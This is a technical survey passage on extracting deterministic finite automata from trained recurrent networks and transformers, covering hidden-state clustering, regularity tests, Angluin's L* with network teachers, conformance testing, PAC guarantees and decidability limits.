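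They also found a network that gave the right answers without the right fixed points. The target automaton had four states, A to D. The symbol b led from each state to the next until D, and the symbol a left every state unchanged. No training string repeated a more than five times. A network with two recurrent units reproduced all the training strings, but under the symbol a it had attractive fixed points only for A and D. The hidden states for B and C lay near the border between the basins of attraction of these two points, where hidden states take several steps to move away.

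The network's answers stayed correct for eight a's after b and ten after bb. As the network read more a's, the hidden states for B drifted towards the fixed point of D, and those for C towards that of A. An automaton extracted from short strings can still be the correct four-state machine, even though the network holds two of those states only briefly. A network with three recurrent units formed all four fixed points and generalised correctly.

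A network with six recurrent units, trained on a seven-state machine from a collection of circuits, lost four of the states through this kind of drift, after 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions of one symbol. Such drift may also explain why Wang and colleagues could extract a correct DFA for the fourth Tomita language from a network that misclassified nearly all strings of length 200.

### Testing for regularity

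In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) asked whether the language of a trained network is regular. They noted that, by Casey's results, the equal-interval grid of Giles and colleagues will recover the automaton of a robust network if the grid is fine enough. They wanted a way to detect when there is no automaton to recover.

Their procedure begins with two regions, the hidden states that the network accepts and those it rejects. It splits each region according to which region each symbol leads to, then splits the new regions in the same way. After n rounds, two hidden states share a region only if the network accepts the same continuations of up to n symbols from both. If every symbol eventually takes each region into a single region, the splitting stops and the resulting DFA matches the network exactly. The splitting never stops if the network's language is not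 regular.

A computer can carry this out only on a finite grid, where it always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore compared a grid of 200 by 200 points with one of 500 by 500. A network that implements a finite automaton should give the same machine on both, and any other network a much larger machine on the finer grid. They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original small sets of strings and measured the largest machine once each network had learned its set:

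| Tomita set | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | States in the minimal DFA | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | already regular |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 states on both grids |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 | already regular |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 states on both grids |
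| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |

The network for Tomita 4 changed abruptly in one epoch (one pass through the training data). After epoch 371, its language was apparently not regular. After epoch 372, the procedure returned the correct four-state DFA, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004.

A network can show regular behaviour without visible clusters in its hidden states. The hidden states of the network for Tomita 5 looked like scattered points, yet the fine grid gave a machine with seven states. Since the procedure returns minimal machines, the network had apparently learned a regular language other than the target.

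Blair and Pollack regard the test as strong evidence rather than proof. Their training sets were also very small, and they suggest that larger ones might have kept the networks closer to regular languages.

### Do clusters match the true states?

More recent studies compare hidden states with a known automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), Michalenko and colleagues looked for a linear function that maps a trained network's hidden states to states of the minimal DFA. Such a function worked very well for small groups of merged DFA states, but not for individual ones. The hidden states therefore reflected the automaton's structure, though some distinctions between its states were harder to decode than others.

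In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on 59 regular languages, most of them from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler gated network), and simple recurrent networks with two kinds of activation function, all in three sizes, with two networks per configuration. They analyzed the 1,350 of the 1,416 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy.

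To score a clustering, they ran each network alongside the true automaton and labelled every hidden vector with the automaton's current state. If a fraction p(q) of the vectors in a cluster is labelled q, the cluster's ambiguity is −Σ p(q) log p(q), with the number of automaton states as the base of the logarithm. The ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors have the same label and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. A cluster divided equally between two states of a four-state automaton scores 0.5.

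Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the true labels, separated the recorded hidden states perfectly in 91% of the networks. K-means, which uses no labels, produced perfectly unambiguous clusters in 58% of the networks when given eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Its average ambiguity at this setting was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. GRUs gave the clearest clusters, and simple networks with the unbounded ReLU activation gave the most ambiguous ones on average.

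Low ambiguity is easy to get with enough clusters, since a cluster with a single vector always scores 0. Mean shift, the method that scored best, sometimes found 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, which is fewer than two vectors per cluster on average. The k-means result is more informative, but the researchers set the number of clusters from the size of the true automaton, which nobody knows in a real application. Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical systems.

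Their training curves help test Kolen's claim that clusters form even without training. In the three networks they tracked, one of each main type, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Contraction alone would not produce that relationship, so training improved the match between clusters and automaton states.

### Checking a state

The number of states after minimization should stop growing as the partition becomes finer. It eventually did for four of Blair and Pollack's seven networks. A fine grid is feasible only for networks with a few hidden units, so larger networks need a method such as CrySSMEx that refines the partition only where conflicts occur.

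The number of extracted states can be stable on short strings even when the network has the slow drift that Tiňo and colleagues found. The best strings for exposing this drift repeat a symbol that keeps the automaton in the same state, because random strings often leave a state before it has time to decay. One of their states lasted for 40 repetitions, so passing a test on strings of length 20 is weak evidence that a state is stable.

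If the hidden states of an untrained network of the same design match the automaton equally well, the trained network's match is no evidence that training created the extracted states. Those states may still be real in Kolen's sense, since the hidden states in each group can lead to the same future outputs.

Interventions test that sense most directly, but replacing the hidden state after one prefix with the hidden state after another reveals nothing new in a recurrent network, because it is the same as running the network on a different string. A more informative test is to move the hidden state to a point that no tested string reaches, such as the centre of its group, and then run many continuations. In the running example's toy network, changing z from 0 to 0.1 after a 1 has no effect on later verdicts, whereas changing d from 0 to 1 makes the network reject everything that follows.

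Tiňo and colleagues started networks with two or three recurrent units from every point of a fine grid of hidden states, ran a set of distinguishing strings, and found connected regions of simple shape whose points all gave the same outputs. For larger networks, one can add random errors to the hidden states and increase them until the network's classifications change, which gives a rough estimate of the ε that Casey's theorem assumes.

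## How can a network be questioned until it yields an automaton?

Query learning defines an automaton's states by how the network classifies strings. It gives two prefixes separate states only after finding a continuation that the network accepts after one prefix and rejects after the other. This applies Nerode's test to the network, so each state of the resulting automaton is distinguished from the others by strings that the network has classified. Methods that group hidden states instead treat nearby vectors as equivalent, and the cases where they are not emerge only later.

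### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm in 1987. It learns a regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct, and the teacher either says yes or gives a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies. If the language is regular and all the answers are right, L* ends with the minimal DFA.

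L* records the answers in an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because there is a suffix that puts one of them in the language and the other outside it. Prefixes with equal rows share a state until a new suffix distinguishes them.

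Before L* can read a DFA from the table, the table must be closed and consistent, two conditions that Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, spell out:

- The table is closed if extending any of its prefixes by one symbol always gives a row that already occurs in it. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that does not exist yet, and L* adds the extended prefix to the table.
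- The table is consistent if two prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after one appends the same symbol to both. Otherwise a single state would need two different transitions on that symbol, and L* adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

Each distinct row then becomes a state. The row of the empty prefix is the start state, and a state is accepting if its prefixes belong to the language.

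For the running example, the strings without adjacent zeros, L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The strings 0 and 1 are legal, and so is the empty string, so all rows are equal and the table is closed and consistent. The first proposed DFA therefore has one state and accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample 00, and L* adds it and its prefix 0 as new rows. The empty prefix and 0 still have equal rows, since both are legal strings. But appending another 0 to each gives 0, which is legal, and 00, which is not. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding the suffix 0:

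| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | reject | reject | dead |
| 1 | accept | accept | A |
| 01 | accept | accept | A |
| 000 | reject | reject | dead |
| 001 | reject | reject | dead |

The table now has three distinct rows, one for each state of the minimal DFA. The prefixes 1, 01, 000 and 001 supply the transitions. For example, 01 has the same row as the empty prefix, so the symbol 1 leads from B back to A. The teacher answers yes to this DFA. The run takes two equivalence queries and membership queries on eleven different strings.

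*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) was apparently the first paper to use a trained network as the teacher. It describes a version of L* that adds a suffix of the counterexample as a column rather than its prefixes as rows. In the running example, the new column is the suffix 0. The prefix 0 then has a row that the table lacks, and after L* adds it, so does 00. This version reaches the same table by restoring closedness instead of consistency.

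### Why equivalence queries are hard

A trained acceptor answers a membership query in a single run. It cannot answer an equivalence query this way, because no finite number of agreeing strings confirms a proposed DFA, although one disagreeing string refutes it. Even the short strings can be too many to check, since an alphabet of 28 symbols has 17 million strings of length five. Comparing the DFA's states with the network's does not help either, because the network's states do not form a finite list. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, so no program can solve it for every network and DFA.

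In practice, one searches for counterexamples and answers yes if a long enough search finds none. False counterexamples are easy to avoid, since one run of the network is enough to check each candidate. The danger is a false yes, which ends the extraction too early. If the search in the running example missed 00 and every other illegal string, the extraction would return the one-state machine that accepts everything.

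### Two automata that check each other

Weiss and colleagues use a second automaton to search for counterexamples. They partition the hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state, and build the automaton with the breadth-first search that Giles and colleagues had applied to their grid. If this automaton and the one that L* proposes disagree on a string, at least one of them does not match the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

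The search follows the same strings through both automata. When it reaches a new region, it pairs the region with the state that the L* automaton reaches on the same string. L* proposes a minimal DFA, in which no two states are equivalent, so each region should pair with only one state. Several regions may pair with the same state, because the partition can be finer than necessary.

A classification conflict occurs when either the network or the L* automaton accepts a string and the other rejects it. L* then uses that string as a counterexample to extend its table.

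A clustering conflict occurs when two strings u and v lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Since those states are not equivalent, there is a suffix z for which the L* automaton accepts one of uz and vz and rejects the other, while the partition automaton must classify them alike. The algorithm runs the network on uz and vz. If the network classifies either string differently from the L* automaton, that string is a counterexample. If both classifications match the L* automaton's, the region contains hidden states from which reading z gives different results, so the algorithm splits the region and restarts the search.

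Suppose L* has proposed the correct three-state DFA for the running example while the partition still consists of one region. The empty string pairs this region with state A, but the string 0 pairs it with state B. The suffix 0 separates the two states, since appending it gives the strings 0 and 00, and the DFA accepts the first and rejects the second. The network does the same, so the partition is too coarse and the region has to be split. For the invented network with two hidden units used to illustrate clustering, three such splits would be enough to produce the groups P, Q, R and S, with R and S both paired with the dead state.

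The method splits a region only after a pair of strings has shown it to be too coarse. A poor partition cannot add states to the result, because the final automaton comes from L*, which needs a separating suffix for every pair of states. This avoids the surplus states that a fixed grid or a large number of clusters produces before minimization, and it answers much of Kolen's objection that extracted states may exist only in the observer's partition. However, a poor partition can still hide a counterexample. The algorithm accepts the DFA when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the DFA matches the network.

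### Splitting regions and stopping

To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine to separate the new hidden state from those that reached the region earlier. This classifier places its border as far as possible from the examples on either side, and their variant allows the border to curve. If it fails to separate all the earlier hidden states from the new one, later conflicts can trigger further splits. Each split adds one region, regardless of how many hidden units the network has.

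Because the algorithm starts from a single region and splits so sparingly, it is likely to accept a wrong DFA early on. In the running example, the search with one region would try only the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the algorithm would accept the one-state machine. Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. They supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and test every proposed DFA on both. They also make the first split much more aggressive than the later ones. It selects the d hidden units whose values differ most between the new hidden state and the average of the earlier ones, and splits each unit's range midway between the two values. With d = 10, which they use in all their experiments, this gives at most 1,024 regions. A grid with two intervals per unit would have 2^50 cells even for their smallest networks.

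They also found that long counterexamples often made the L* automaton grow rapidly without generalising well, so their search returns the shortest one available.

For some networks, the two automata take very long to agree, and the DFA can grow beyond 30,000 states. This tends to happen when the network has not learned its target properly, because L* treats all of the network's classifications as correct and adds states to reproduce each error. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a time limit, after which they return the last DFA that L* proposed. This DFA has a transition for every state and symbol, so it can classify any string even if the extraction is unfinished. They chose it over the partition automaton, which they found was often less accurate.

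### Speed and size

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer GRUs and LSTMs, which were far larger than the networks in most earlier extraction work. They trained one GRU with hidden size 100 on each of the seven Tomita languages, and the method extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds.

They then generated random minimal DFAs with ten states over three letters and trained nine GRUs on them, three of each hidden size. Each extraction had 30 seconds:

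| Hidden size | States in the extracted DFAs | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | all three reached the limit |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 11 seconds on average |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | all three reached the limit |

In all three groups, the DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of length 1,000. In a larger set of 54 networks, which included LSTMs and five-state targets, 36 extractions ended before the limit with a DFA identical to the target. One extraction ended too early and returned a two-state DFA for a network trained on a five-state language, which lowered the average agreement for its group of three networks to about 93%. A larger d might have prevented the false yes.

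The figures are good evidence that the method finds small automata quickly in large networks. They are weak evidence on whether it captures a network's mistakes, because these networks made almost none. The method also found strings that other networks misclassified despite perfect test scores, which is better evidence that it captures mistakes.

The equal-interval grid did much worse on the same networks. With only two intervals per unit and a limit of 1,000 seconds, it did not produce a complete DFA. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and could read almost no strings of length 1,000 to the end, because transitions were missing. On the strings they could read, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the grid was so fine that each visited hidden state had its own cell, in which case the machine only repeats the network's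 recorded classifications.

### Random search on balanced parentheses

To test whether using the second automaton works better than trying random strings, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of lower-case letters and parentheses, in which every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. No DFA recognises this language at every nesting depth, so each DFA that L* proposes can at best be correct up to some depth. They ran L* for 400 seconds with each kind of search. The random search tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first.

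| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network | Greatest depth handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

The agreement figures come from the networks' training strings, more than half of which were balanced, so a DFA that rejects everything would have scored badly. The search using the two automata found each counterexample within 14 seconds, and almost every one was a plain nest of parentheses one level deeper than the last. On the GRU, the random search took 33 seconds to find its second counterexample and then found no more. On the LSTM, its third took almost four minutes. It also returned strings such as "tg(gu()uh)", which contain letters irrelevant to the nesting.

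K-means with up to 100 clusters did not yield a DFA that was correct to any depth. Its best DFAs came close to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

Uniform random sampling is poor at finding disagreements between the DFA and the network in this test. A random string of four symbols from this alphabet is "(())" about once in 615,000 tries. A sampler that drew parentheses more often than letters, or made small changes to training strings, would have reached nested strings much sooner. Uniform sampling is adequate for the running example, since half of all strings of length four contain two adjacent zeros. It needs no access to hidden states, and a long run of agreement limits how often the DFA can disagree with the network on strings drawn in the same way. It fails when the two disagree only on strings that the sampler almost never draws.

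### Conformance testing

Software engineers face a similar problem when they check whether a program matches a model of its behavior. Their method, conformance testing, uses the model to choose the tests. A typical test string consists of a prefix that leads to a chosen state of the proposed automaton, a short middle part, and a suffix that distinguishes some of the automaton's states from one another.

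Suppose L* has proposed a DFA that handles parentheses up to depth 2. The suffix "))" separates the state the DFA reaches after "((" from the dead state. Inserting "()" between this prefix and suffix gives "((()))", which the DFA rejects and a well-trained network accepts. There are only 784 two-symbol middle parts, so a systematic search soon finds this string, whereas a uniform sampler produces it about once in 480 million strings of length six.

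Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined query learning with model-guided conformance testing. They compared this approach with other leading extraction methods and found counterexamples to automata that those methods had produced. The other methods had missed that some networks had generalised imprecisely. A single counterexample proves that an automaton differs from the network, but it does not show how often they disagree.

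Conformance testing needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs, so it works on any acceptor, including a transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state to partition. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) outline their testing-based method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. The method won first place in TAYSIR, a competition to extract simple models from RNNs and transformers.

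Such tests can miss errors that only a longer middle part would trigger. For example, they would probably not catch a network that accepts 00 only after twenty ones, because the correct three-state DFA returns to state A after every 1 and so gives no reason to try twenty of them. Testing every middle part of that length would take about a million strings for each state.

### Hyperplanes instead of trained classifiers

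Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep the comparison between an L* automaton and a partition but replace the support vector machine with a formula. If the hidden states h₁ and h₂ are in conflict, they compute

z = h₂ − h₁,  m = (h₁ + h₂)/2,

and assign any other hidden state h in the region according to the sign of z·(h − m). The border is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in higher dimensions. It runs through the midpoint m at right angles to the line from h₁ to h₂, so each hidden state goes with whichever of the two lies nearer.

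In the invented two-unit network, the empty prefix has the hidden state (0.10, 0.20) and the prefix 0 has (0.82, 0.15), so z = (0.72, −0.05) and m = (0.46, 0.175). The prefix 01 has the hidden state h = (0.14, 0.31), so z · (h − m) is about −0.24. This is negative, so 01 is on the same side of the border as the empty prefix, which is correct because both belong to state A. A flat border is less flexible than a curved one, but it may be enough for most networks, given how often Muškardin and colleagues could separate hidden states with a linear classifier.

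The equivalence check also differs from the original. It tries strings systematically and stops once they are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample. It also stops after more than ten splits without a counterexample, or after ten seconds.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this procedure on 27 regular languages, including Tomita's seven, with small LSTMs and GRUs of 16 hidden units. The extracted DFA agreed with the network on all test strings, to the reported precision, for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Using support vector machines instead of hyperplanes made extraction significantly slower for both kinds of network. For the LSTM trained on Tomita 1, the time rose from 0.23 to 2.18 seconds. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region reduced the number of splits but not the total time, because the clustering took as long as it saved.

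One of the LSTMs had learned Tomita 5 badly and classified only 83% of strings correctly. The DFA extracted from it agreed with the network on every test string, so it also classified 83% correctly. The DFA accepted all the strings in the language and about as many outside it.

The test strings had at most 15 symbols, or 10 for languages over three-letter alphabets, and the equivalence check had already tried many of the same strings. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence about longer strings, on which slow drift in the hidden states can change whether a network accepts them.

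Twenty-six of the languages were also small, needing at most seven states. The exception contains the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1, and a DFA for it needs 32 states because it has to remember the last five symbols. The LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly for this language, but when the ten seconds ran out, L* had proposed a DFA with 28 states that agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. Splits that take less computation help little with such a language, because the observation table grows with the number of states and takes more work to fill.

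## What can query learning guarantee, and where does theory set limits?

L* provably finds the minimal DFA quickly if the teacher answers every membership and equivalence query correctly. A trained network can answer only the membership queries, so the guarantees for an extraction depend on what replaces the equivalence query.

### With a perfect teacher

Suppose the minimal DFA for the network's language has m states, the alphabet has k symbols, and the longest counterexample has n symbols. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that L* needs at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries. L* creates a new state only after a suffix has separated it from all the others, so it never proposes a DFA with more than m states. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so L*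 finishes after at most m equivalence queries.

To find the new state, L* replaces a beginning of the counterexample with the prefix that represents, in its table, the state the proposed DFA reaches after reading that beginning. The network disagrees with the DFA on the original counterexample but gives the DFA's wrong answer once the whole string is replaced. Its answer must flip somewhere in between, and a binary search finds the place with about log₂ n queries. In the running example, the one-state DFA receives the counterexample 00. Replacing the first 0 with the empty prefix leaves 0, and the network's answer flips from reject to accept. So the prefix 0 needs its own state, and the suffix 0 separates it from the empty prefix.

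For a ten-state DFA over three letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the bound is 10 equivalence queries and about 500 membership queries. But m is the number of states in the smallest DFA for the network's language, which may be far more than the target language requires. If the network's language is not regular, no finite m exists and the bound does not apply.

### Learning from examples or membership queries alone

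The task is much harder for a learner that only receives a fixed set of labelled strings. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with such a set is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that, for some DFAs, predicting the labels of random strings even slightly better than chance is as hard as breaking the RSA cipher (recounted in Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026, *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*). Their result applies to any kind of predictor, including neural networks. Both results concern the worst case, and small automata such as Tomita's are often easy to learn from examples.

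Membership queries alone are not enough for efficient learning. Suppose a network accepts a single secret string of 20 binary symbols. By an argument in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), each membership query may rule out only one candidate, so a learner may need more than a million queries. L* with a perfect teacher needs roughly 1,500, because it first proposes a DFA that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string. The teacher has done the hard part of the search, which an extraction method must do itself when it replaces the teacher.

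### Random strings instead of equivalence queries

Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random strings. The user chooses a distribution D over strings, an error ε and a failure probability δ. The learner draws strings from D and compares the proposed DFA with the network on each. A string on which they disagree serves as the counterexample. If they agree on every string, the learner stops. The final DFA is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it has at most an ε chance of disagreeing with the network on a random string from D.

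Numbering the checks from i = 0, check i draws

q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

strings. A DFA whose error exceeds ε survives q random strings with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than δ/2^(i+1) for this q. Over all the checks, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which equals δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check needs 369 strings and each later check about 69 more. Ten checks together need about 6,800 strings, regardless of how large the network is.

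The guarantee allows rare errors. Suppose the network handles the running example correctly except that it accepts 00 after twenty ones. Among uniformly random strings of 30 symbols, at most about one in 466,000 contains that pattern, so the correct three-state DFA easily meets ε = 0.01 even though it doesn't reproduce the network's error. An ε small enough to exclude such an error would require about 1.7 million strings for the first check alone.

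The guarantee also does not cover strings that D never produces, such as the long repetitions of one symbol that expose slowly drifting hidden states. If D instead samples strings of 50 symbols uniformly, only about one in 34,000 has no adjacent zeros, so a DFA that rejects everything would also meet ε = 0.01. The choice of D therefore matters at least as much as the choice of ε and δ.

### Networks whose language is not regular

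Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine applied this approach to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). Their probabilistic algorithm constructs a DFA that is approximately correct with respect to the network, so that people can understand the network's classifications and software can verify them. Mayr, Yovine and Visca later used a PAC learner of this kind to check requirements on recurrent networks in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

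Barbot, Bollig and colleagues point out that the PAC version of L* can be applied to any device, regular or not. The calculation above does not depend on a DFA for the network existing, so the error bound holds if the learner stops after a successful check. But without a finite m, the learner is not guaranteed to stop, because failed checks can keep adding states forever. A practical implementation therefore needs a limit on states or time. A DFA returned at that limit has not passed a check, but one can still estimate its error on a fresh random sample.

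The learner may also stop too soon. In the parentheses experiment of Weiss and colleagues, a DFA extracted from the GRU disagreed with the network on 13% of the network's training strings, but random search found no further counterexample. Deep nesting is so rare in random strings that a DFA correct only to depth 2 can have a tiny error under the sampling distribution.

### Comparing a network with a machine when the weights are known

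All of this treats the network as a black box. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, assume instead that the network's parameters are known and ask which comparisons an algorithm could make. Their networks are language models with one hidden layer. Each string's weight is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and of the end marker. They compare these networks with probabilistic automata, including PDFAs, in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol.

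| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the network and a given PDFA agree on every string? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | not computable |
| Does a given DFA accept any string whose weight reaches a threshold c? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | undecidable |
| Do the network and a PDFA agree on all strings up to length N? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | EXP-hard |
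| Do the network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some string? | consistent, any computable activation | decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on some string up to length N? | consistent, any computable activation; also LSTMs, GRUs and low precision | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every network and machine. The proof for the first row uses a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program, one step per input symbol. The alphabet has a single letter, and until the program halts, the network gives that letter and the end marker a probability of 1/2 each. A one-state PDFA gives the same probabilities at every step. The two agree on every string exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The second row follows because any distance is zero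 exactly when the two agree on every string.

The simulated program stores its memory in the digits of a hidden value, much as the running example's toy network uses z to store the string it has read. This requires unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finite precision, so the question is decidable in principle, but deciding it is rarely practical. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the question is also undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

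An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This result is milder than it sounds because the proof again uses a one-letter alphabet, which leaves only N + 1 strings to compare. The difficulty comes from writing N in binary, where 23 digits can represent millions of steps.

A network is consistent if its probabilities over all strings add up to 1. For such a network, an algorithm can check whether any string's probability under the network differs from its probability under the automaton by more than c. It goes through the strings one by one until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under either, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The procedure always ends, but possibly after an astronomical number of strings.

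It is also rather weak, because two models can assign nearly equal probabilities to every string and still never generate the same one. For example, if each model spreads its probability evenly over a different half of the binary strings of length 50, their probabilities differ by at most 2^−49 on any string.

The NP-hardness proof translates a logical formula into a probabilistic automaton in which one symbol can lead to several states. Each string of n symbols assigns true or false to the formula's n variables, and the automaton gives the string a higher probability when the assignment satisfies more clauses. The proof compares this automaton with a network that has two hidden units and no memory. Because the network is so simple, the result extends easily to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with two-bit weights. But this also means that the difficulty comes from the automaton, and the proof doesn't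 establish the same hardness for deterministic machines such as PDFAs.

### Learning from the next symbols a model allows

Besides membership, a language model's outputs show which symbols may come next. Bhattamishra and colleagues study how much this helps a learner. Their learner receives strings from the language. For every prefix, it also receives whether the prefix is in the language and which symbols can still lead to a string that is. In the running example, the information given with the string 10 is that both symbols may follow the empty prefix and the prefix 1, but only 1 may follow 10. For a language model, a sampling rule that discards unlikely symbols determines which symbols are allowed, and the learner tries to describe all the strings the model can generate under that rule.

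These labels give the learner negative information even when every example belongs to the language. Strings of ones are consistent with both "only ones" and "all strings", but a label that forbids 0 rules out "all strings". Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that any two different minimal DFAs give different labels on some string of the target language, provided that language is not empty. For the network with the secret string, 21 queries are enough because the labels reveal the secret one symbol at a time.

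Next-symbol labels do not remove the hardness that Kearns and Valiant found. The proof takes a language of binary strings of length N and adds one symbol to each string. A longer string belongs to the new language if it ends in 1 or if its first N symbols belonged to the old one. Until N symbols have been read, both next symbols are allowed and no prefix is itself in the new language. After N symbols, 1 is always allowed, and 0 is allowed if and only if those N symbols form a string in the old language. Anyone who could learn the next-symbol labels efficiently could therefore learn the old language from ordinary labels. Learning can also fail when membership queries return all these labels. If a language contains every string that ends in a secret suffix, any prefix can still lead to a member, so the next-symbol labels give no information about the suffix.

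The algorithm L*nsp solves this by sampling strings from the model and comparing their labels with those of the proposed DFA. If the DFA allows a symbol that the model forbids, the algorithm follows the DFA to an accepting state and obtains a string that the model rejects. If the DFA forbids a symbol that the model allows, the algorithm has the model complete the string. Both cases produce an ordinary counterexample for L*. If the model's possible strings form a regular language, the resulting DFA is PAC with respect to the strings the model generates, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. This choice of D is less arbitrary than uniform sampling, though errors that the model rarely makes will also be rare in the sample.

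Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on transformers trained on eleven regular languages whose DFAs have 2 to 86 states. For languages of nested brackets with limited depth, it recovered the target with about 100 sampled strings. Ordinary L*, which compared only accept-or-reject labels, failed even with 1,000 strings on the bracket languages where they compared the two algorithms.

On parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, L*nsp exposed errors that did not appear in a transformer's own output, but it did not do so in every run. One transformer generated 1,000 strings without a mistake. Using these strings and its own queries to the transformer, L*nsp extracted a DFA with 26 states instead of the target's two. Comparing the two DFAs produced 1,000 strings on which they disagreed, and the transformer was wrong on 987 of them. With only 100 sampled strings, all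 ten runs returned the two-state target and missed these errors. The reported averages imply that three of the ten runs with 1,000 strings also found no disagreement.

They also applied L*nsp to language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters that read text byte by byte. A prompt described a language and gave examples, and the models could output only its symbols and a line break. For the larger model, the extracted DFAs matched all the labels of a fresh string far more often than the target DFA did, except where the target was already perfect:

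| Language | States, target | States, extracted | Match, target DFA | Match, extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 35 | 0% | 99.6% |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 128 | 76.6% | 96.4% |
| Parity | 2 | 39 | 2.7% | 98.1% |
| Nested brackets, one type, depth up to 4 | 6 | 99 | 73.3% | 97.8% |

A single wrong label counts as a failure for the whole string, so the 0% for Tomita 4 doesn't mean the model generated only illegal strings. But the comparison is good evidence of fidelity, because a machine that merely reproduced the target would have scored badly. The result also depends on the sampling rule. When the researchers made the rule slightly more permissive, the DFA extracted from the smaller model for Tomita 2 misclassified more than 500 strings, up from two.

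With two types of brackets, fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were correct, and the algorithm had built more than 1,000 states without finding a consistent DFA. The computation it needs grows with the product of the numbers of states, suffixes and symbols, so even with a polynomial bound, it can be impractical for a poorly trained model or one with a large vocabulary.

### What access to the weights adds

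Reading the weights can overcome limits on the number of queries. For example, someone who inspects the network with the secret string may find the string in its weights without trying a million candidates, although nothing guarantees this. The results of Marzouk and de la Higuera still apply, because they already assume that the weights are known.

Knowing the network's internals can also limit how long the test strings need to be. If the network's language needs at most N states, any DFA with m states that disagrees with it does so on some string shorter than m + N symbols. For example, the robust two-unit network that illustrated Casey's theorem needs at most 154 states. Confirming a three-state DFA would therefore require checking strings of up to 155 symbols, and although there are finitely many, there are far too many to try them all.

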